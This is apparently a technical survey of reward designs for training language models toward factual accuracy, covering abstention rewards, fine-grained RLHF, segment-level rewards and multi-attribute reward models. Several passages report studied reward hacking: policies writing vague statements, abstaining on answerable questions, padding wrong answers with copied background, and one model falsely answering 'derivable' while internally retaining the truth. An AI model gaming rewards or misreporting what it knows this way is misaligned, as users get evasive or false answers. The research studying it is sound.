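The binary retrieval-augmented reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, unlike precision, gives no partial credit to an answer with some errors. A verifier model checks the whole answer against retrieved passages, and the reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict doesn't lower the reward.

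In theory, an all-or-nothing reward favors short answers even more strongly. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being error-free, compared with 36% for one with 20 claims, though the expected precision is 0.95 for both. An all-or-nothing reward also gives less guidance, because fixing one of two errors among 20 claims raises precision from 0.90 to 0.95 but leaves the all-or-nothing reward at 0.

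Its strength is that it ignores small differences, which are often noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. GRPO can magnify this noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Four answers with precisions of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 get the same advantages as answers with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

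Chen, Asai and colleagues compared the rewards on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers, as judged by a language model:

| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore precision | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward cut the average number of claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model trained with the VeriScore reward tended to write vague, high-level statements that were hard to get wrong. This VeriScore reward had no relevance term, so the experiment did not test the full reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

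Binary rewards seem to work well only if something else keeps the answers informative. When the same researchers turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, general quality still suffered. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, one model learned to give short, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Wang and colleagues used a binary reward without any KL penalty in their 2025 experiment, and their model lost almost half of its correct claims on document questions. In their brief comparison, a graded reward did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims.

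### When answering pays

For a short question, the policy can answer or say that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. If abstaining has its own reward, the same reasoning gives a threshold of $(R_{\text{abstain}} - R_{\text{wrong}})/(R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}})$. Small changes in the rewards imply very different behaviour:

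| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0%, so always |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100%, so never |

The first row is right-or-wrong marking, which makes even a wild guess worthwhile. Wang and colleagues used the second row for short questions in 2025. The fourth is the correctness term in KnowRL, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues tested. The last row is the binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives "I don't know" full marks because that answer contradicts nothing.

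Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so without the KL penalty, a policy that never answered would get the maximum reward. With the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities of answering correctly and abstaining by the same factor, and makes wrong answers very rare. If the reference model is right 30% of the time on a question, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong 60% of the time, the optimal policy is right about 75% of the time and abstains about 25% of the time. If the reference model is never right, the optimal policy almost always abstains. On new questions, the policy can only approximate this by judging its own confidence.

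The trained 8-billion-parameter model learned fairly well when to abstain. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, it abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it answer every question, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training did not seem to have made it forget answers.

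### The drift into abstaining

The ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1 should produce a policy that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that training often makes the model abstain more than this. Early on, many GRPO groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earns the highest reward in such a group, so it becomes more likely, even on questions the model could have answered. In one run with small batches, the model soon abstained on everything, and learning stopped because every response in a group earned the same reward.

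Their method, KARL, changes the reward according to the group. If at least one answer in the group is correct, correct answers earn 1, and abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for anything else, which prevents early abstention from taking over. The second stage uses the KARL reward throughout. Results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, were:

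| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Whether KARL is better than the ternary reward depends on how harmful wrong answers are. KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With Qwen2.5, that threshold was only about 0.75. KARL also penalises abstaining if even one answer in a group of eight is correct, which is a low bar for deciding that the model knows the answer. A question that the model gets right only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of meeting it.

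Raising the penalty for errors may not have the intended effect either. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lone answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 3. A penalty of 3 is meant to teach the model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, but that threshold would fall to 50% once answers became rare.

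They also prove that, under certain conditions, the KL penalty can't stop a policy's drift into abstention. The reward's effect on the policy and the penalty's opposing effect both shrink towards zero as the probability of answering does. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

One approach is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence $u$. The reward for the reported confidence is $1-(Y-u)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when $u$ equals the true chance of being right. Developers can then hide answers with confidence below whatever threshold they choose. By contrast, a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets one confidence threshold, and changing it generally means retraining, as *Reinforcement Learning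 Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that stating the threshold or penalty in the prompt has had little effect in earlier reinforcement-learning experiments.

### Factual accuracy and honesty

A claim is factually accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches the model's own beliefs. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but inaccurate, while one that states a guessed date as fact is dishonest about its uncertainty, even if the date is correct.

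Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced a model that was dishonest in this sense. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof earned a reward $b$, even when the answer was false. Answering "underivable" earned $r$, but only with a correct list of everything that did follow, which the model managed with probability $p$. At the start of training, falsely answering "derivable" therefore earned more on average whenever $b > pr$. When $pr$ was well below $b$, the model learned to call nearly everything derivable. Yet in the simpler version of the task, a linear classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still distinguish derivable from underivable problems afterward, which indicates that the model had kept the information but stopped reporting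 it.

The rewards in this section mostly measure accuracy, or a stand-in for it:

| Reward | What it checks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | Retrieved passages | Support for the claims made |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | Retrieved passages | Absence of detected contradictions |
| Ternary reward | A known answer | Accuracy, with an option to decline |
| KARL | A known answer and the policy's other attempts | Accuracy, and roughly whether the model can answer |
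| Checklist and truthfulness model | Verified claims from the pretrained model | Overlap between what the model can say and what Wikipedia supports |
| Confidence report | Whether the answer was right | Calibration |

None of these methods directly compares a claim with what the model holds to be true. KARL and the checklist come closer than claim precision because they use the model's own samples to estimate what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues describe their design as a trade-off between honesty and correctness, because training the model to express what it already knows can't add new facts and may reinforce old mistakes. The confidence report fits one part of Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty, that a model's confidence should match its accuracy.

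A model that learns to abstain also hasn't necessarily become more honest. In one test, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to half of their training prompts, telling the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model didn't recognise a single unanswerable question, because it had learned to follow the instruction rather than to admit ignorance in general.

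## Rewarding parts of an answer

Claim-by-claim checks find the false statements in an answer, but most methods that use them combine the results into one score for the whole answer. It is then hard to tell during training which words raised or lowered the score, which is called the credit assignment problem. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to ease this problem with Fine-Grained RLHF, which rewards each part of an answer as the policy finishes writing it and uses separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

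### What the annotators marked

The main task was answering ambiguous questions, such as when the French joined the American Revolution. The answer could be 1775, when France began secretly shipping supplies, or 1778, when it signed an alliance. The model received Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts, so it did not have to rely on memory.

The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a 2019 model with about 770 million parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions. Fifteen workers highlighted text in these answers that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that contradicted the passages or had no support in them. They also listed the passage sentences containing anything important that an answer had left out. About three quarters of the highlighted errors were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent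 text, and three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore judged relevance by sub-sentence, factual accuracy by sentence and completeness by whole answer. The percentages include agreement by chance.

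Marking one answer took about six minutes. For comparison, the same workers gave ordinary preferences between four answers to each question, which took about as long. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### Three rewards and where they land

A separate reward model learned from each kind of judgement. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, using the passages as evidence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It learns from pairs of answers, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

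The reward for the token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$ of the answer, and $T_j^k$ is the position of that segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual KL penalty. Wu and colleagues set the weights $w_k$ to 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

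In their example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first states, wrongly, that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. Neither sentence contains a comma, so each is a single sub-sentence. With a completeness score of 1, and leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

| Reward | End of first sentence | End of second sentence |
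|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Factuality | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | – | +0.3 |
| **Fine-grained total** | **−0.2** | **+1.1** |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0 | −0.35 |

In ordinary RLHF, PPO passes the gap between the final −0.35 and the value model's estimate back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by $\lambda$ at each step. Suppose the answer has 30 tokens, the first sentence ends at token 12, and the value model predicted a total reward of 0. With $\lambda = 0.99$, which Wu and colleagues used for ordinary RLHF, token 10 in the false sentence gets an advantage of about −0.29 and token 28 in the true one gets about −0.34. Training therefore lowers the probability of both sentences, and it lowers that of the true one slightly more.

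Suppose the value model predicted a fine-grained reward of 0.5 for each sentence. The first sentence's reward is 0.7 lower than predicted, and the second's is 0.6 higher. With $\lambda = 0.95$, their setting for fine-grained rewards, token 10 gets an advantage of about −0.42 and token 28 gets +0.54, so training discourages the false sentence and encourages the true one. A very good value model could achieve something similar with a single reward by lowering its estimate as soon as the false sentence appeared. Segment-level rewards make this easier because the value model has less to learn.

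The fine-grained rewards for this answer add up to +0.9, even though it answers the user's question incorrectly. Each extra sentence that is true and relevant adds 0.8. A true but irrelevant sentence adds 0.2, because its factuality reward is larger than its relevance penalty.

### Moving the same reward in a toxicity test

Wu and colleagues first tested segment-level rewards on a single attribute, toxicity. They trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without toxic language, and measured toxicity with Perspective, a classifier that gives text a score from 0 to 1. In the whole-answer version, the reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. In the sentence-level version, the reward for each sentence was the score of the text before it was added minus the score after. If the score went from 0.1 to 0.6 and then to 0.5, the reward was −0.5 for the first sentence and +0.1 for the second.

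These changes add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. The two versions therefore rank complete texts for the same prompt in the same order and differ only in where they place the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of credit assignment.

For each prompt, the researchers took the most toxic of four continuations. Its toxicity averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with the whole-answer reward and 0.081 after training with the sentence-level reward. The model trained with the sentence-level reward also learned faster and produced more fluent text. However, the continuations were at most 48 tokens long. Perspective also supplied both the training reward and the final measurement, so the test doesn't show how people would rate the results.

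### Results on questions

On 948 test questions, Wu and colleagues used the three reward models to score each policy:

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all training answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

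These scores favour Fine-Grained RLHF because its policy trained against the same three models. Human evaluation of answers to 200 questions is better evidence. Workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in its answers than in those from ordinary RLHF. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

The difference in overall quality was smaller. Workers preferred Fine-Grained RLHF on 30.5% of questions (61) and ordinary RLHF on 24.5% (49), and called the remaining 45% ties. Chance could easily produce a gap this small. Ordinary RLHF was also a weak baseline, since its reward model correctly predicted workers' preferences only 57.2% of the time.

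### How the three rewards compete

The researchers trained three policies with different relevance weights and left the other two weights unchanged:

| Relevance weight | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

A higher relevance weight produced shorter answers that stayed on topic but left more out. The formula helps explain this, because a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas adds 0.1 to the reward at the highest of these weights and 0.3 at the lowest. Lowering the weight therefore increases the reward for background information.

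More surprisingly, shorter answers were less factual. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in sentences that directly answered the question, while background copied from the passages was usually correct. A policy can therefore raise its share of factual sentences by surrounding a wrong answer with copied background.

Removing one reward at a time had larger effects. On the development questions, the results were:

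| Reward removed | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Removing the factuality reward led it to answer without using the passages and make more things up. Removing the completeness reward hurt the answers least, probably because the factuality reward also encourages the policy to include material from the passages.

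The relevance and completeness rewards also conflicted during training. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Factuality improved throughout. Developers can adjust the reward weights to get shorter or fuller answers, but each change requires a new training run, and its effect is hard to predict beforehand.

### Limits of the original experiment

T5-large was small even in 2023, and supplying the passages made factual errors much easier to detect than in open conversation. The three kinds of error are also tailored to this task, so a developer working on code or medical advice would have to define new ones, choose a segment size for each and collect new annotations.

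The reward models were often wrong, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. Wu and colleagues read 20 of the relevance model's errors, and all 20 involved background information, whose relevance is a matter of judgement. The factuality model often made errors when a sentence rephrased a passage instead of copying it, which may have further pushed the policy towards copying.

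The data and reward models have lasted longer than the policy. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reuses both to test methods for balancing several objectives.

### Letting a model find the errors

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* left open whether a language model could replace the human annotators. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) tried this by having GPT-3.5 highlight the parts of each output that had earned or lost reward. Their method adds small rewards for the highlighted tokens to the ordinary reward given at the end of the output. On the toxicity test, it lowered GPT-2 large's score to 0.050, compared with 0.081 for Fine-Grained RLHF.

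The placement of these rewards mattered. When Cao and colleagues scattered the same proportion of rewards over random tokens, the benefit disappeared. A stronger critic was not essential, however. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, acting as both policy and critic, reached a toxicity of 0.176, compared with 0.276 for PPO with only the final reward. (This was the worst of 25 continuations instead of four, so the figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-2.)

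*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses written criticism. GPT-4o explains what is good and bad about an answer, then quotes the spans that justify its comments. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to write both the criticism and the list of spans. Each token in a good span earns +1, each token in a poor span −1 and every other token 0. Longer spans therefore add or subtract more in total, so a single wrong digit can be penalized less than a clumsy phrase.

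With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, Text2Grad did better than PPO trained with a single score per answer. Its summaries scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, against 0.262 for PPO. It averaged 66.1% on four sets of programming problems, against 62.5% for PPO. When the researchers labelled about 70% of tokens instead of selected spans, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels fell on function words such as "the". When GPT-4o marked spans without first explaining its reasoning, the programming score dropped to 59.2%, below PPO's.

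The learned reward model was much better at finding faults in code than in answers to general questions. In code, 84% of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's labels, and it found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as poor. For general questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. A policy trained on such marks will often receive a penalty for the wrong tokens.

Marking spans with a large model during training is slow, especially if the model has to search for evidence. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a faster way to mark factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labels factual spans as supported or hallucinated. Small classifiers called probes then learn to predict these labels from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model, and their predictions are used as the reward. Because the copy is frozen, the policy can't earn reward by changing the activity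 that the probes read.

### Learning segment rewards from whole-answer preferences

Other methods need no marked spans. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained a segment-level reward model on ordinary comparisons of whole answers. They start a new segment wherever the supervised model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, since the words within a phrase are usually easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model scores each segment, and the average replaces the single score in the Bradley–Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

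The comparisons determine only the average segment scores. Two segments scoring 1 and −1 have the same average as two scoring 0, so a single comparison can't show which segment was better. The reward model has to learn this from patterns across many answers, such as a phrase that keeps appearing in the preferred ones. Its segment scores are guesses about what drove people's choices, whereas Wu and colleagues' workers marked the errors directly.

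Yin and colleagues compared segments of different sizes on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's answer beat one from GPT-4:

| Reward given to | Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | Phi-3.1-mini (3.8 billion) | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 31.3% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Sentence | 32.8% | – | – |
| Token | 27.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| Segment | 34.0% | 28.5% | 30.4% |

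Segment rewards performed best in all three models, but smaller units did not always help. In Phi-3-mini, token rewards did worse than a single reward. Sentence rewards produced the longest answers, and on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, they fell behind the single reward once scores were corrected for length. Length also accounts for some of the gain from segment rewards. With Llama 3, their lead over the single reward on AlpacaEval was 7.6 percentage points before the length correction and 3.9 after it.

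Applying an ordinary reward model to each segment lowered Phi-3-mini's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 18.9% before training to 14.4% and shortened its answers by more than half. An ordinary reward model learns only from finished answers, so its scores for unfinished ones can be unreliable. The segment-level method also needs to adjust for position, because typical rewards vary across an answer. When Yin and colleagues left out this adjustment, the score fell from 31.1% to about 20%, well below the 27.1% for a single reward.

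Several other methods divide up a coarser reward. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a sentence-level model that also learns from whole-answer preferences. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides each sentence's reward among its tokens without changing the total. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses an existing reward model and estimates how much its score would change if a blank padding token replaced each token in turn.

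### Sending each reward to the tokens it concerns

When a policy trains on several rewards at once, each may depend on different words in the answer. If the answer is a database query, a formatting reward depends on the tags around it, while a correctness reward may depend on one column name. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a missing tag can reduce the credit a correct query gets.

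*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to find the tokens relevant to each written criterion. Its training examples include answers that a language model has changed as little as possible to break a criterion. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, do without the extra model. Their method, MRTPO, runs the finished answer through the policy twice, once with the information used to check a reward, such as the correct query, and once without it. A token is relevant if this information changes the policy's predictions at that point. If $q_t$ is the size of the change at token $t$ and $\bar q$ is the average over the answer, the token's share of the advantage has the weight

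$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q},$$

where $\beta$ now sets how much of the advantage follows relevance. At $\beta = 0.5$, a token with four times the average relevance gets a weight of 2.5, and one with no relevance gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the method moves credit around without adding any.

MRTPO improved modestly on spreading each reward evenly. It raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 68.6% in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model. On instruction-following tests, the average score rose by about 1 point, although the larger model's score on one benchmark fell by nearly 2 points.

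### Whether denser rewards are worth their cost

Finer rewards usually require more computation, so a fair comparison should let the simpler method use the same amount. Cao and colleagues did this for Llama 2 on the toxicity test, and their method still performed better. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in mathematics, after 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters.

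Their main dense reward splits a solution into six segments. At each split, the model writes four continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from there. A segment's reward is the change in that chance. If two of the four continuations succeed before a segment and one succeeds after it, the segment gets −0.25. More splits and continuations require more computation, a problem that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, also describes.

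After the same number of updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 1.5 points higher with the dense reward than with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With equal numbers of tokens, the dense reward allowed 50 updates instead of 584, and the model scored 14.3 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. With equal training time, it scored 7.8 points lower. Singh and colleagues also trained four variants for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use its full token budget. All four scored lower than ordinary GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

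In a separate experiment, giving the dense reward a high weight reduced accuracy by 12.4 points relative to ordinary GRPO, even with equal numbers of updates. The reward still pointed in a useful direction when Singh and colleagues checked it during training, but the policy had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with a low weight, which suggests over-optimisation. In 43 runs on a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, no dense setting beat the average gain from rewarding the final answer alone. A few pilot runs on Microsoft's Phi-4 were positive, but each used only one random seed.

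These results don't directly contradict the work on open-ended answers. Wu and colleagues' three reward models added only about 1% to training time, so the extra compute needed to sample continuations is not a concern for them. The rewards also draw on different information. Singh and colleagues' rewards estimate whether a solution will reach the right answer, which GRPO can already learn by comparing complete solutions. Workers who mark false sentences, or a model that searches the web for evidence, give the policy information that a single preference score may miss.

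## Scoring whole answers on several named attributes

Marking the errors inside an answer, as Wu and colleagues' workers did, is slow. A simpler way to score attributes separately is to grade the whole answer on each one. A rater might give an answer 4 out of 4 for coherence but 1 for correctness. A reward model then learns to predict both grades.

### From comparisons to grades

An absolute rating grades one answer on a fixed scale instead of comparing it with another. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 240,000 answers, GPT-4 graded each answer on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score. Developers often turn such grades into comparisons to train a Bradley–Terry reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that this discards information.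 A pair graded 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair graded 3 and 2, although the first gap is four times as large.

The conversion can also hide a conflict between attributes. Developers usually pick the winner by the overall score or by the average of the other four grades. Suppose answer A gets 5 for instruction following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while answer B gets 3, 5, 4 and 3 for the same attributes. A wins on the average, 4 to 3.75, and the label doesn't record that B was much more truthful.

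A regression reward model learns from the grades directly. Its final layer has one output per attribute instead of a single output. If $f(x,y)$ is the network's internal representation of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, $W$ is the final layer and $s$ is the list of grades, the loss is

$$\lVert W^\top f(x,y) - s \rVert^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared errors. Predicting 3 and 2 for an answer with grades of 4 and 1 gives a loss of 2.

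Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, predicted grades mean roughly the same thing for every prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their regression model's scores usually stayed within the raters' range of 0 to 4, while the scores from their best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer can therefore remove every training example whose predicted grade falls below a chosen standard. When there are many answers, grading also needs fewer judgements than comparing every pair, since ten answers need ten gradings but form 45 pairs.

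However, grades on a five-point scale are too coarse to record some small differences that comparisons capture. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* graded two answers and then chose between them. When both answers had the same helpfulness grade, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Who gives the grades

NVIDIA built its HelpSteer datasets from human grades. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States grade 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgement of the answer. Correctness means that it includes all the relevant facts and has no errors, and coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is the level of expertise needed to write the answer, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

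Each answer in HelpSteer had only one rater. For its successor, HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA hired about 1,000 people and had at least three of them grade each of 21,362 answers. Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of unreliable raters helped raise it to 0.71, and a final filter raised it to 0.79.

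Some of this improvement came from discarding gradings that disagreed. NVIDIA collected up to five gradings per answer but kept only the three closest to one another. It then removed about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness grades still differed by more than 2 points. Altogether, it excluded about half of the gradings. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that raters can differ because of personal preference as well as mistakes, but a reward model trained on the remaining gradings learns only a consensus view of each attribute.

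The cleaner data greatly improved results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher. NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset, and the model's RewardBench score was 66.1 with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2. The five attributes and the regression method were the same, so the 22.7-point gain came from better answers and grades.

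UltraFeedback is much larger because GPT-4 did the grading. *HelpSteer* criticises such grades because GPT-4's biases are unclear and people often don't check the grades. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its models' output to train competing models, which was one reason NVIDIA paid people to grade instead.

### How many qualities the grades measure

Five grades don't necessarily measure five different things. This table shows how closely each grade followed helpfulness in the two datasets, and how well raters agreed on it in the final version of HelpSteer2:

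| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one grade that the other can predict. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone predicts about 89% of the variation in helpfulness, so the two grades are nearly redundant. In HelpSteer, correctness predicts 72.7%. *HelpSteer* reports that all four attributes together predict 73.0%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing once correctness is known.

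This doesn't prove that people care about little besides correctness, because the same person gave all five grades, and a good overall impression of an answer may have raised its correctness grade too. NVIDIA's definition of correctness also includes completeness, which overlaps with helpfulness. Coherence grades in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation to measure, and raters often disagreed about that variation.

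Complexity and verbosity are useful because they are more distinct from helpfulness. A reward model that predicts verbosity separately is less likely to treat length as quality, a common fault of single-score rewards. But low correlation with helpfulness doesn't make an attribute worth rewarding. In Open Assistant, an earlier dataset graded by volunteers, the correlation with overall quality was −0.10 for humour and 0.34 for creativity. Humour and creativity matter for writing a comic poem but not for sorting customer complaints.

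### Asking for particular grades

Once a model can predict grades, developers can use them without any reinforcement learning. SteerLM, an NVIDIA method from 2023, trains a language model to write answers that match requested grades. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the attribute grades of an answer.
2. Use it to grade a large collection of existing answers.
3. Fine-tune a language model on these answers, with the grades included in the input, so that it learns what an answer with those grades looks like.
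4. Sample new answers from the fine-tuned model, and train further on good and varied ones.

With SteerLM, a user can ask for high correctness and low verbosity, then change the request for the next prompt without retraining the model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning learns only from answers worth imitating, but SteerLM can also learn from poor answers because their low grades identify them as poor.

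For *HelpSteer*, NVIDIA trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way but skipped the fourth step, which had added little. The grade predictor covered nine attributes, four of them from Open Assistant. The model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades. At the time, this was the best result for an open model trained without data from a stronger model.

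By default, NVIDIA requested the top grade for every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which it set to 0. This included maximum verbosity and complexity, and GPT-4 may have rated the answers higher for the extra detail. Requested grades can also conflict. For example, an answer can hardly be very detailed with a verbosity of 0, and the training data will contain few examples of unusual combinations.

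### Nineteen attributes in ArmoRM

Reinforcement learning normally needs a single number as the reward, so a model that predicts several grades needs a rule for combining them. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, learns to weight the grades differently for each prompt. For example, it can give the most weight to safety for a question about explosives and to helpfulness for a maths question.

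They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and added a linear layer with 19 outputs on top. They rescaled all the grades to between 0 and 1, then fitted the layer to about 585,400 graded examples from eight datasets. Each answer had grades for only some attributes, so they computed the loss on those alone.

ArmoRM's 19 outputs include the five HelpSteer attributes, five from UltraFeedback, five for code and one for safety. The other three are general quality scores from other datasets. Several outputs overlap, so the model measures fewer than 19 distinct qualities. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include a helpfulness score, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The researchers kept such pairs separate because different raters had followed different instructions.

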